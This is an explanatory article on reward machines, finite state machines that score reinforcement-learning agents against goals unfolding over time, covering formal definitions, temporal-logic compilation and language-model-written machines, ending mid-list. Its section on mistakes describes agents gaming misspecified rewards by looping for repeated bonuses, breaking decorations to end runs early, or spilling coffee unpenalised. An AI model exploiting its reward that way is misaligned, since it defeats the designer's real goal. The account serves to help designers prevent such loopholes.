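# Reward machines: scoring an agent's behaviour against goals that unfold over time

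## What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite state machine that scores behaviour as it unfolds. At each step it takes as input which of a chosen set of events have just happened, moves from one internal state to another based on those events, and outputs a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced it in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Reward machines are meant for temporally extended goals, which depend on what happens over a series of steps. One example is "get coffee, then go to the office", because a robot's final position does not show whether it got the coffee first.

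### Agents, returns and the Markov assumption

In reinforcement learning, an agent, the program that makes the choices, acts in an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a robot in a building, the state might be its position on the floor plan, and the actions might be moves in four directions. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

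The agent's aim is the largest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return, and the same reward on the tenth step adds only 0.387, so reaching a reward sooner gives a higher return. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and then follows a given policy. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Many training methods estimate these values from experience.

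The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and that the reward r(s, a, s′) depends only on the current step. Such a reward is Markovian, while one that also depends on earlier history is non-Markovian. Q-values rely on this assumption because each is assigned to a state and an action regardless of the route that led there, which makes sense only if the route doesn't affect future rewards. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that the assumption is harder to meet for rewards than for state transitions. One can usually describe a robot's state in a way that makes its movements Markovian, but people often want to reward behaviour that stretches over time.

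### Why the current step is not enough

The 2018 paper introduced the standard example, a small office building, which papers from 2026 still use. The building is a 12 by 9 grid with some walls. Some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office or one of four markers, A to D. Others hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The agent must bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. It gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise.

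*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces a successful run through this grid. The agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and goes down twice to reach the office at (4,4). Another agent could start at the same cell and go straight down to the office. Both runs end with the same step, from (4,5) to (4,4). The reward for that step should be 1 in the coffee run and 0 in the direct run, but r(s, a, s′) can give it only one value. If the value is 1, the agent is rewarded even without fetching coffee, and training will teach it to go straight to the office because that route is shorter. If the value is 0, the agent gets no reward for delivering coffee.

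Giving half the reward at the coffee machine and half at the office does not fix this. An agent without coffee would still collect the office half, and it could collect the coffee half repeatedly by stepping on and off the coffee machine's cell.

At (4,6) the agent should go left if it has no coffee yet and down if it has. A policy that depends only on position cannot do both, so a record of whether the agent has coffee must be an input to the policy as well as to the reward.

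A reward is non-Markovian only relative to a particular description of the state, and a rich enough description always makes it Markovian. In this example, the state could include "carrying coffee". But Bacchus and colleagues pointed out that it takes considerable cleverness to work out by hand what to add and to keep the addition small.

The problem also arises outside errands. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of traces. They proved that each definition allows tasks that no Markovian reward can capture. In one example with two states and two actions, every policy is acceptable except the one that picks the second action in both states. Any Markovian reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the forbidden one optimal.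 But if the acceptable policies may differ in value, so long as each beats the forbidden one, a slightly lower reward for the second action is enough.

Dropping the Markov assumption altogether is not attractive either. Abel and colleagues doubted that rewards over arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In the office grid, 20 steps allow 4²⁰ sequences of moves, which is more than a trillion. But the only parts of the history that matter for the coffee task are whether the agent has picked up coffee and whether it has broken anything.

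### Events, labels and the machine

A finite state machine keeps just that much of the past. It has a fixed, finite number of states, is in exactly one of them at a time, and moves between them according to its input. A subway turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person pushing through locks it again. The result of a push depends on whether a coin came first, much as the result of arriving at the office should depend on what happened before.

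The input to a reward machine is a set of events. An event is a yes-or-no fact about a step, such as "the agent is at the office", and the designer fixes the set of possible events, P, in advance. The office grid's eight events are coffee, mail, office, decoration, and the markers A, B, C and D. A labelling function L takes a step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of events that hold at it. For example, the step from (4,6) left to (3,6) gets the label {coffee}, and a step onto an empty cell gets the empty set. Formally, L maps S × A × S to 2^P, where S is the set of environment states, A the set of actions and 2^P the set of all subsets of P. The machine's transitions depend on the environment only through these labels.

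In their revised account, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, which reached its journal form in 2022, define the machine as a tuple (U, u0, F, δu, δr):

- U is a finite set of machine states. Each one stands for a stage of the task.
- u0 is the member of U in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U. The machine stops when it reaches one. F can be empty, which suits a task with no end, such as a patrol.
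- δu is the transition function. Given the current machine state and the current set of events, it returns the next machine state: δu: U × 2^P → U ∪ F.
- δr is the reward output, and it comes in a simple and a general form.

In the simple form, δr: U × 2^P → ℝ takes the machine state and the events and returns a number. In the general form, δr: U → [S × A × S → ℝ] takes only the machine state and returns a reward function, which then scores the current step. A general machine could, for instance, penalise a delivery robot for the energy each movement uses, and penalise it more heavily once it is carrying a hot drink. Every simple machine has an equivalent general machine, whose reward function for each machine state u applies the labelling function L to the step and returns the simple machine's number, δr(u, L(s, a, s′)).

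The form of a reward machine affects how much it depends on the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes doing without a labelling function, and objects that ordinary reward machines cannot represent even Markovian tasks unless the labelling function is suitable. This is true of the simple form. If two steps deserve different rewards but carry the same events, a simple machine in a given state has to give both the same reward. The general form avoids this problem because a machine with a single state can output any Markovian reward function whole. When the reward depends on the past, though, both forms need good labels, because δu has no other input.

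### The coffee machine at work

The machine for the coffee task has two ordinary states, u0 (no coffee yet) and u1 (carrying coffee), and two terminal states, here called "done" and "broken".

| Machine state | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | coffee, no decoration | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | neither coffee nor decoration | u0 | 0 |
| u0 | decoration | broken | 0 |
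| u1 | office, no decoration | done | 1 |
| u1 | neither office nor decoration | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | decoration | broken | 0 |

Small differences in a machine's conditions can change which behaviour it rewards. In the 2018 version of this machine, arriving at the office with coffee gave a reward of 1 regardless of what else was true, so an agent that reached the office and broke a decoration in the same step would still have earned it. The revised version also requires that no decoration breaks. The two versions behave the same on this grid because no cell is both an office and a decoration, but they might differ in another building.

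Here is the machine on the two runs from before.

| Run | Step | Move | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee run | 1 | left to (3,6) | {coffee} | u0 → u1 | 0 |
| Coffee run | 2 | right to (4,6) | {} | u1 → u1 | 0 |
| Coffee run | 3 | down to (4,5) | {} | u1 → u1 | 0 |
| Coffee run | 4 | down to (4,4) | {office} | u1 → done | 1 |
| Direct run | 1 | down to (4,5) | {} | u0 → u0 | 0 |
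| Direct run | 2 | down to (4,4) | {office} | u0 → u0 | 0 |

Both runs end with the same move and the same event, but the machine gives that step a reward of 1 in the run that collects the coffee first and 0 in the direct run, because it is in a different state each time. The direct run can still succeed, since the machine is still in u0 and the agent can go back for the coffee and return.

### Product states

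The table's result for one step holds in general. A product state ⟨s, u⟩ pairs the environment state s with the machine state u. The final step of the coffee run starts from ⟨(4,5), u1⟩, and that of the direct run starts from ⟨(4,5), u0⟩. These are different product states, so an ordinary reward function can give the two steps different rewards.

For the pairs to form a proper Markov decision process, the next pair must also depend only on the current pair and the action. It does. The environment moves to s′ with its usual probability p(s′ | s, a), and the machine state follows from the step by a fixed rule:

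u′ = δu(u, L(s, a, s′))

The pair (s′, u′) therefore has the same probability as s′ alone, and the pair of s′ with any other machine state has probability 0.

The reward is r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δr(u)(s, a, s′), or δr(u, L(s, a, s′)) for a simple machine. Both formulas depend only on the current pair ⟨s, u⟩, the action and the next environment state, so the reward is Markovian over pairs even where it is non-Markovian over environment states. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, the reward is zero. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy over the pairs earns the same expected discounted return in this enlarged process as in the original task with its machine attached. Any standard training method therefore applies unchanged and keeps any guarantee of finding an optimal policy.

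Adding the machine state keeps the problem small in this case. The grid has 108 cells and the machine has two ordinary states, which makes 216 product states, or 864 Q-values with four actions, in place of a trillion histories. The machine state gives the policy the memory it lacked, so at (4,6) it can choose left in u0 and down in u1. The agent has to keep track of the machine state whenever it acts. Parac and colleagues state that this works only if the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the run. If the labelling function misses the coffee, the machine stays in u0 and the delivery earns no reward.

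### Where the idea came from

The idea of adding the relevant past to the state is older than reward machines. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues gave an example in which an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. They wrote such conditions in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "at some point in the past", and attached a number to each formula. The reward at any moment is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. Their algorithm labelled each environment state with the part of the past needed to evaluate the formulas, which produced an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are very close to product states. However, they were working on planning, where the planner is given the transition probabilities and can compute a policy from them.

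In a 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues brought the machine into reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from experience. In their version, the designer writes the machine directly and the agent can inspect it. They argued that reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a black box for no good reason, because even if the agent doesn't know how the environment behaves, a person had to program the reward. An agent with access to that program can tell that the coffee task has two stages and use this to learn faster.

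The definition has changed since the 2018 version, which had no terminal states, attached reward functions to pairs of machine states, and applied the labelling function only to the state just reached. Parac and colleagues (2026) and *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, again attach rewards to pairs of machine states, but as plain numbers rather than functions. Both also designate one accepting state for success and one rejecting state, which for Parac and colleagues means a failure the agent cannot recover from. All these versions give the same rewards for the coffee task, but they can differ on other tasks. A machine that assigns rewards by pairs of states must give the same reward every time it stays in a given state, while the simple form of the revised definition can give different rewards for different events.

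Cognitive scientists later adopted the name. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024; journal version 2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 of the games into goal programs, which are goals written in a small formal language with scoring rules. Their interpreter turns a goal program into a state machine and runs it over a recorded trace to give a score. They call the interpreter a reward machine and credit the earlier work as its inspiration.

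The two uses differ in when the score arrives and what it is for. Toro Icarte and colleagues run the machine alongside an agent in training. Each reward can change what the agent does next, and the policy needs the machine state as an input at every step. Davidson and colleagues run their interpreter over traces that people have already produced, and use the results to study the games and check the translations; no agent learns from them. The stepping is much the same in both cases. The table shows scores for finished traces of the coffee run and the direct run, but the same machine would have given the same rewards, step by step, to an agent still on its way to the office.

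## Writing a goal as a state machine

A designer can draw a reward machine by hand, compile it from a formula or a plan, or have a language model write it from a description in ordinary language. Drawing one by hand comes down to five decisions:

1. Choose the events that a detector will report. If the reward should depend on something, there has to be an event for it.
2. Decide what the machine has to remember. Two histories can share a machine state if whatever happens next would earn the same rewards after either of them.
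3. Draw a state for each such group of histories, and check that every possible set of events matches exactly one edge out of each state. Many edges will be loops back to the same state.
4. Write a reward on each edge. On most edges it is 0.
5. Mark the terminal states, for success and for failures that the agent cannot undo.

The hard part is usually working out what the machine has to remember. It can help to write the reward as an ordinary program first and see which variables have to keep their values from one step to the next. *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (McIlraith, 2021) does this for a patrol of the office building, in which the agent repeatedly visits the markers A, B, C and D in order. The program needs only a counter, which rises from 0 to 3 as the agent reaches A, B and C. When the agent reaches D, the counter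 returns to 0 and the program gives a reward of 1. The counter has four possible values, so the machine has four states. They form a ring, and the agent receives the reward on the transition from the last state back to the first.

### Coffee and mail in either order

Suppose the agent must bring coffee and the mail to the office, fetching them in either order. The events are coffee, mail and office. The machine must track which items the agent has collected. Each is either collected or not, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 non-terminal states.

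| Machine state | Collected so far | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | nothing | coffee | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | nothing | mail | u2 | 0 |
| u1 | coffee | mail | u3 | 0 |
| u2 | mail | coffee | u3 | 0 |
| u3 | coffee and mail | office | done | 1 |

On any other events, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues count nine edges in this machine: the five in the table and one loop on each of the four states.

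The reward machine needs separate states u1 and u2 to track which item the agent has. Merging them into one state for "has one item" would let an agent with coffee visit the coffee machine again and move the reward machine to u3 without collecting the mail. Both routes can end in u3 because, once the agent has both items, the same behaviour earns the same reward whichever item came first. Each further item in such a task doubles the number of states.

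The loops also mean that if the agent reaches the office too early, the machine stays in the same state and the agent can go back for what is missing. A description in words often doesn't specify what happens in this case. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in any order, before reaching a door, while always avoiding lava. If the robot touches the door first, it might have failed, or it might only have to come back later. Both readings fit the description, but the first needs edges from the early states to a failure state, and the second needs loops.

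### Goals as formulas

Graphs become tedious to draw as conditions pile up. Temporal logic lets a designer write down the conditions and leave the states to software. A common choice for tasks that end is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. Its formulas combine events with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and with operators about time, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

- X φ ("next") means that there is a next step and φ holds there.
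- F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Only the operators X and U are basic, since F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. The formula ¬office U coffee, for example, means that the agent eventually gets coffee and stays out of the office until then.

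The coffee goal from the previous section becomes

F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

The formula means that the agent is at the coffee machine at some step and at the office at some later step, and never breaks a decoration. The X is needed because "eventually" includes the present step. Without it, a single step with both coffee and office would satisfy the first half of the formula, whereas the hand-drawn machine needs two separate steps.

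De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that LTLf cannot express everything that a finite state machine can check. For example, a machine with two states can check whether an agent has rung a bell an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can. They proposed a richer logic, LDLf, which can express everything a finite state machine can check and needs essentially no extra computation.

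### From the formula to the machine

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a state machine that pays no reward and only accepts or rejects a trace. One way to build it is to rewrite the formula after each step, so that what is left describes the rest of the trace. The rules are:

- An event becomes true if it happened at this step, and false if it did not.
- X φ becomes φ.
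- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, where φ′ is φ after rewriting. Either the step has already dealt with φ or it is still to come.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ φ U ψ).

In general, the rule for X must also require another step to follow. The coffee formula doesn't need this requirement, because F office is false if no steps are left.

Take a step with coffee and no decoration. The rules turn F(coffee ∧ X F office) into F office ∨ F(coffee ∧ X F office). Any trace that satisfies the right-hand half also visits the office, so the whole expression simplifies to F office. The other half of the goal, G ¬decoration, stays as it is. Repeating this for every kind of step produces only four different formulas, counting "false":

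| Formula before the step | Events | Formula after the step |
|---|---|---|
| F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | coffee, no decoration | F office ∧ G ¬decoration |
| F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | neither | unchanged |
| F office ∧ G ¬decoration | office, no decoration | G ¬decoration |
| F office ∧ G ¬decoration | neither | unchanged |
| G ¬decoration | no decoration | unchanged |
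| any of these | decoration | false |

Each formula is one state of the automaton, and together they match the hand-drawn machine's u0, u1, "done" and "broken". A state accepts if a trace that stopped there would satisfy its formula. An outstanding F is not satisfied, because the required event never happened, while an outstanding G is satisfied, because nothing violated it. So G ¬decoration is the only accepting state.

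The automaton still needs rewards. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) describes how to translate the formula into an automaton and then the automaton into a reward machine, with the reward tied to reaching an accepting state. If the machine gives a reward of 1 on the edge into the state G ¬decoration and the run ends there, the result is exactly the coffee reward machine, and the ban on broken decorations covers only the steps up to the delivery. Umili and colleagues attach rewards to states instead of edges. If the accepting state gives a reward of 1 and the run continues, the agent receives another 1 at every step after the delivery, which can add up to a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9.

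The automaton can also be enormous. Every rewritten formula is a combination of pieces of the original. With n pieces, there are 2ⁿ ways to make each piece true or false. Two formulas differ only if they have different truth values in at least one of these cases, so there can be up to 2^(2ⁿ) different formulas. The coffee formula has three pieces, F(coffee ∧ X F office), F office and G ¬decoration, which allow up to 256 states, but its automaton needs only four. With five pieces, the maximum is above four billion. Umili and colleagues report that the automaton is often quite small in practice, and software exists to compute it.

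*Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) improves exponentially on this worst case by using formulas that refer only to the current and earlier steps. The coffee goal would then be that the agent is at the office now, was at the coffee machine at some earlier step, and has never broken a decoration. These formulas can express the same goals as LTLf, but converting between the two takes a lot of computation, so the designer has to write the goal in the past form from the start.

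### One target for many languages

Some goals are easy to write in temporal logic, others as regular expressions or in Golog, a language for programming agents. The first training methods to exploit a goal's structure were each built for one language, such as a subset of temporal logic, and each new language would have needed its own. Camacho and colleagues therefore proposed reward machines as a "lingua franca". Designers would write goals in any language, software would translate them into reward machines, and training methods would only have to handle reward machines. Supporting five languages with four training methods would then take five translators and four methods, instead of twenty language-specific versions. Designers could also combine rewards written in different languages.

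Translation software preserves a formula exactly, including any mistakes in it. Camacho and colleagues give the example goal "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight", for an agent in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft. Their formula is G(is_night → at_shelter), where → means "implies". This requires the agent to be in the shed from the first step of the night. An agent that is still outdoors when night begins has already broken the rule and cannot make up for it by walking to the shed, although most people would probably accept that as following the instruction.

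Whether an event lasts also matters. McIlraith writes "eventually hold the key, and then have the door open" as F(hold_key ∧ X open_door), which requires the door to be open right after a step on which the agent holds the key. This works because the agent can carry the key across the building and still be holding it just before the door opens. The same pattern fails for the office robot because "coffee" holds only on the coffee machine's cell. F(coffee ∧ X office) would therefore require the office to be one step from the coffee machine.

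### Machines from plans

A correct formula can still give the agent little help. The goal F bridge, "eventually have a bridge", compiles into a machine with two states, so the agent gets no sign of progress until the bridge exists. A more detailed formula would show the steps, but the designer might then fix an order that the task does not need. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) raises both problems and points out that an unnecessary order can keep the agent from learning the best policy for the task. If the machine requires a before b when b first would be quicker, training can find the best policy for the machine but not for the task.

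Automated planning can generate the machine. The designer lists abstract actions, with what each one needs and what it changes. In one Minecraft-like example, the agent can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. A planner then finds every partial-order plan for the goal, each a set of actions ordered only where necessary. The example has two such plans, one for each kind of bridge. In each, the agent can collect the two materials in either order, so there are four possible sequences.

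The states of the resulting machine are the partial histories that occur in any of these sequences, plus a goal state. The machine for the bridge has nine states. It could have seven, because the construction keeps "wood, then iron" separate from "iron, then wood", and "wood, then grass" separate from "grass, then wood", although the order makes no difference to what follows. Every transition gives a reward of −1 except the one that reaches the goal, which gives 0, so quicker solutions score higher.

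Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good, from every starting state, as the best policy under a machine built from any one of the plans, because the permissive machine rewards every behaviour that a single-plan machine rewards. They also prove that the policy reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps if the list of actions is adequate, meaning it includes every milestone on the quickest route. This guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the designer forgets that grass can make a bridge.

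In experiments, agents trained for 10 million steps on each of ten maps for three tasks. Agents with the permissive machine earned higher rewards than those with single-plan machines on all three tasks, but took longer to converge. On one map, the agent had to collect either gold or a gem. The agent with the permissive machine went for the gem and needed 60 steps, the same as an agent whose machine encoded only the gem plan. An agent restricted to reaching the gold by rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one restricted to the iron bridge had still not learned to finish the task after 10 million training steps. The permissive machine can also be larger, since the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

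### From a sentence to a machine

Using formulas or lists of actions still requires someone who can write them. *RM-VLM* instead starts from a sentence such as "Open both the drawer and the window". One model, Gemma-4-31B, writes the reward machine and finds the events in images.

The model first receives descriptions of all the tasks in an environment, the scene and its physical constraints, such as that a locked drawer cannot open. From these it proposes one set of events for the tasks to share. Then, for each task, it writes a small reward machine for every sub-goal that the agent can pursue independently, such as one for the drawer and one for the window. Software combines these into one machine whose state records the state of each. To tie the events to images, the model answers a question about each event in recorded runs, such as "Is the drawer open?", using one example image where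 the event holds and one where it does not. The machine keeps track of history, so these questions can be about single images. In one environment, where the events are the agent picking up objects, the model instead receives the whole run and reports when each object disappears.

The researchers tested this on twelve tasks in three simulated environments: a grid of coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube, and a room seen in first person. They had the model write each machine ten times and compared the results with machines written by an expert. A machine counted as a match if it had the same shortest successful event sequences as the expert's, up to 15 steps long. All 120 machines matched when the model used the expert's events, and 114 matched when it used its own. The other six were malformed, for instance because two edges applied to the same events.

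The model did worse when asked for one complete machine instead of several small ones, failing all ten attempts on each of three robot-arm tasks that can be done in more than one order. A complete machine has to spell out every possible order, whereas the software that combines the small machines handles this automatically.

These results do not quite show that the whole process works from sentence to trained agent. To compare machines that used different events, the researchers had the same model translate its own events into the expert's, so a translation mistake could have hidden a real difference. They also trained the agents on the expert's events and machines, not the generated ones, so the training results are evidence about finding events in images and learning from the rewards.

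Agents trained with reward machines on fixed sets of recorded runs succeeded in 53% to 100% of test runs, depending on the task. The researchers also trained agents in three ways that used no reward machine. Two had the vision model judge progress or success on the whole task directly, and the third imitated the recorded runs. None of the three did better than the reward machine on any task. Their highest success rate was 73% on one task and no more than 44% on any other. When the task was to visit all six shapes in the grid in a partly fixed order, these agents almost never succeeded, while those trained with the reward machine succeeded in 98% of test runs.

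The weakest result, 53%, came from the task of closing and locking the drawer and window. The same training method reached 97% with perfect event labels, so errors in reading the images account for most of the failures. The model correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images, and whether the drawer was open in 75%. It was right at least 97% of the time about the locks and about whether the cube was in the drawer. The training method also mattered, since another method reached 92% with the same imperfect labels.

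### How mistakes show in behaviour

A mistake in a reward machine may not show until the agent has trained on it, and then it shows as odd behaviour. Take a reward that the agent can collect forever. Suppose the designer of the coffee machine wants to encourage the agent to fetch coffee and adds a rule that pays 0.2 whenever the coffee event happens. Once the agent has its coffee, it can reach the office in three steps, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Or it can step off the coffee machine's cell and back on for as long as the run lasts. That pays 0.2 on every second step, and if the run never ends it is worth

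0.2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.95

So the best policy never goes to the office. During training, the return would look good while deliveries fell to zero. Giving the bonus only on the edge from u0 to u1 fixes this, because the machine can cross that edge only once in a run.

The instructions that *RM-VLM* gives its language model guard against a similar loop. A robot that has opened the drawer could close it and open it again to earn the reward a second time. The instructions therefore call for a reward of 1 for reaching a small machine's success state and −1 for leaving it, so reopening the drawer gains nothing. For a simple machine, a designer can search for such loops before training, because unlimited reward requires a cycle in the graph whose rewards add up to more than zero. But the patrol machine has such a cycle on purpose, so a person still has to judge whether each cycle the search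 finds is a mistake.

Two events in the same step cause a different problem. In the table for coffee and mail, u0 has one edge for coffee and another for mail. If the agent picks up both at once, both edges apply. Software that takes the first match would move to u1, and the agent would have to pick up the mail again even though it already has it. If the mail can be picked up only once, the agent can never finish. The designer should make the two edges exclusive (coffee without mail, mail without coffee) and add an edge from u0 straight to u3 for both.

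McIlraith's patrol program and patrol machine also behave differently if A and B hold at the same time. The program checks the markers one after another, so its counter would go from 0 to 2, while the machine would move only one state. This cannot happen on the office grid, because each marker has its own cell. Umili and colleagues note that when at most one event can hold at a time, the machine can take single events as input instead of sets of events. With the office grid's eight events, that leaves nine possible inputs, including "nothing happened", instead of 256.

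If a reward machine is missing a failure edge, the agent can learn a shortcut that the designer meant to forbid. The nine-edge machine for coffee and mail has no edge for decorations, so an agent trained on it will walk through them whenever that is quicker. With γ = 0.9, a two-step detour around them reduces the discounted reward for the delivery by 19%. Each of the four states needs its own edge to a failure state. If the designer forgets only the one from u3, the agent will avoid the decorations until it has both items, then walk through them if that is the shortest way to the office.

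Failure edges can encourage failure when every step carries a penalty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, delivery takes 13 steps and adds a reward of 1, and breaking a decoration ends the run with no further penalty. Delivering then gives a total reward of −12 before discounting. Walking into a decoration two steps away gives −2, so the agent learns to break a decoration as soon as possible. To prevent this, the failure edge needs a penalty larger than the total step penalty for finishing the job.

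Side effects that the designer did not think of are the hardest to fix. If the robot spills coffee in the corridor and no event covers spills, the step has the same label as a clean one, and the machine moves to the same next state. The general form of the machine could still penalise the spill directly, but only if the environment state records spills and the designer thought to include the penalty. Otherwise, the agent will spill coffee whenever doing so saves time and still get a perfect score.

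Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may neglect to penalise some unwanted change, and that the agent may find unintended ways to maximise its reward. They say that using a reward machine does not in general solve this, although it may make goals that unfold over time simpler to write down. One direction they suggest is to let people draw only the graph and have software infer the rewards for each machine state from demonstrations of the task.

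## Scoring a recorded trace with a goal program

People who invent games tend to think in terms of points, such as five for every ball in the bin or ten for each different object, scored before time runs out. Davidson and colleagues designed their goal programs around rules of this kind, and their interpreter calculates the score from a recording of what a player did.

The recordings come from the online experiment in which people invented games for a simulated bedroom. Each participant explored the room, which held balls, blocks, a bin and everyday objects, and then described a game in text boxes for its setup, play and scoring. Participants could then play their game and revise it. The software recorded every environment state and action, and started a new trace for each phase and each time a participant reset the room. The experiment produced 382 traces and, after exclusions, 98 games.

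### The four parts of a goal program

The researchers started with PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, and changed it whenever a participant's game needed something it lacked. A program in the resulting language has two required parts, gameplay preferences and scoring, and up to two optional ones.

- **Setup** describes how the player must arrange the room before play. A condition marked "game-conserved" must stay true throughout. If the player puts the bin on the bed as a target, for example, it has to stay there. A condition marked "game-optional" may lapse, as when balls start on the desk and the player picks them up to throw them.
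- **Gameplay preferences** describe the behaviour that matters in the game, such as throwing a ball into the bin. Despite the name, which comes from PDDL, a preference is simply a pattern that the interpreter looks for in the trace.
- **Terminal conditions** end the game when the total time, the total score or the number of matches reaches a limit. Without them, the game ends when the player chooses.
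- **Scoring** turns matches into points, using counting rules and ordinary arithmetic.

One participant's game uses all four. The player sets a green golf ball near the door, where it must stay, and places at least one dodgeball near it. The player then stands beside the golf ball and the door and throws dodgeballs at a bin. The game ends once the player has thrown the same dodgeball twice or thrown three different objects. Each different object that lands in the bin earns 10 points, so the maximum score is 30.

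Preferences are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests with slots for objects. The predicate `agent_holds` has one slot, and putting a particular dodgeball in it gives the event "the agent is holding this dodgeball". The language has no predicate for throwing. A throw is a pattern over time: the agent holds a ball, then the ball moves without the agent holding it, then it stops. Here is a preference for a throw that ends in the bin:

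```
(exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)
  (then
    (once (agent_holds ?b))                             ; in the agent's hands
    (hold (and (in_motion ?b) (not (agent_holds ?b))))  ; flying or rolling
    (once (and (in ?h ?b) (not (in_motion ?b))))))      ; at rest in the bin
```

The variables `?b` and `?h` stand for any ball and any bin, and `(in ?h ?b)` means that the ball is in the bin. The middle line, where the ball is loose and moving, is the most common temporal condition in the dataset, occurring 62 times in the 98 programs.

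### Conditions over time

A preference either uses `at-end`, which tests the last state of the game, or `then`, which looks for a run of consecutive states. `at-end` suits building and tidying games, where only the finished tower or the tidy shelf counts. Inside a `then`, the conditions must hold one after another, and every state in the run must belong to one of them. There are three main kinds:

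- `once` needs a condition to be true in a single state. If the agent carries the ball around for fifty states before throwing it, only the last of the fifty belongs to the match.
- `hold` needs a condition to be true in every state after the one that met the previous condition and before the one that meets the next. At the start or end of a `then`, where it has a neighbour on only one side, a single state is enough.
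- `hold-while` works like `hold` but adds further conditions, each of which must be true at some point along the way. They must occur in the order listed and in different states. With it, a designer can require the ball to hit a ramp on its way to the bin.

Davidson and colleagues found `then` more convenient than temporal logic, but they also give a translation. In the LTLf notation of the previous section, with "rest" standing for whatever follows, it comes to this:

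| Goal program | Temporal logic |
|---|---|
| once ψ, then the rest | ψ ∧ X(rest) |
| hold ψ, then the rest | ψ U rest |
| hold-while ψ with α, then the rest | ψ U (ψ ∧ α ∧ X(ψ U rest)) |

If "flying" means that the ball is moving and the agent is not holding it, the throw into the bin becomes

agent_holds ∧ X(flying U (in_bin ∧ ¬in_motion))

For a throw that must also hit the ramp, the formula is

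agent_holds ∧ X(flying U (flying ∧ touch_ramp ∧ X(flying U (in_bin ∧ ¬in_motion))))

The translation leaves out `at-end`, but LTLf can express it as F(ψ ∧ ¬X true), because only the last state has no next state.

A detail of the published translation could change a score. The translation ends each formula with "X true" to allow anything to happen after the match. On a finite trace, though, X also requires a next state to exist. Under that reading, the formula would reject a recording in which the ball comes to rest in the last state, which is clearly not the intention.

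The other detail is whether the ball has to fly at all. The supplement says that `hold` has no minimum number of states, but its definition of "until" requires at least one, and so does the template that turns programs into English. Suppose the agent places a ball in the bin, and the ball is in the agent's hands in one recorded state and at rest in the bin in the next. This counts as a throw only if `hold` can cover zero states.

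These formulas describe a match from its first state. Putting F in front of one gives a formula for the whole trace, which is true if at least one throw succeeds. Because it is true whether one throw succeeds or three, it can't be used to award five points for each. The interpreter has to find and record every match.

### Running the program

Davidson and colleagues describe the interpreter in outline. It parses the program into a state machine, goes through the environment states and the player's actions in order, tracks progress on each part of the program, and emits a reward according to the scoring rule. The definitions of the operators determine most of what has to happen in between:

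1. Parse the program. Each `then` becomes a chain of stages, and each `at-end` becomes a test for the last state.
2. Bind the variables to objects. With a dodgeball, a golf ball and one bin in the room, there are two ways to fill `?b` and `?h`. Each gets its own partial match, since one ball may still be rolling when the agent picks up the other.
3. Test the predicates on the current state, for each set of objects.
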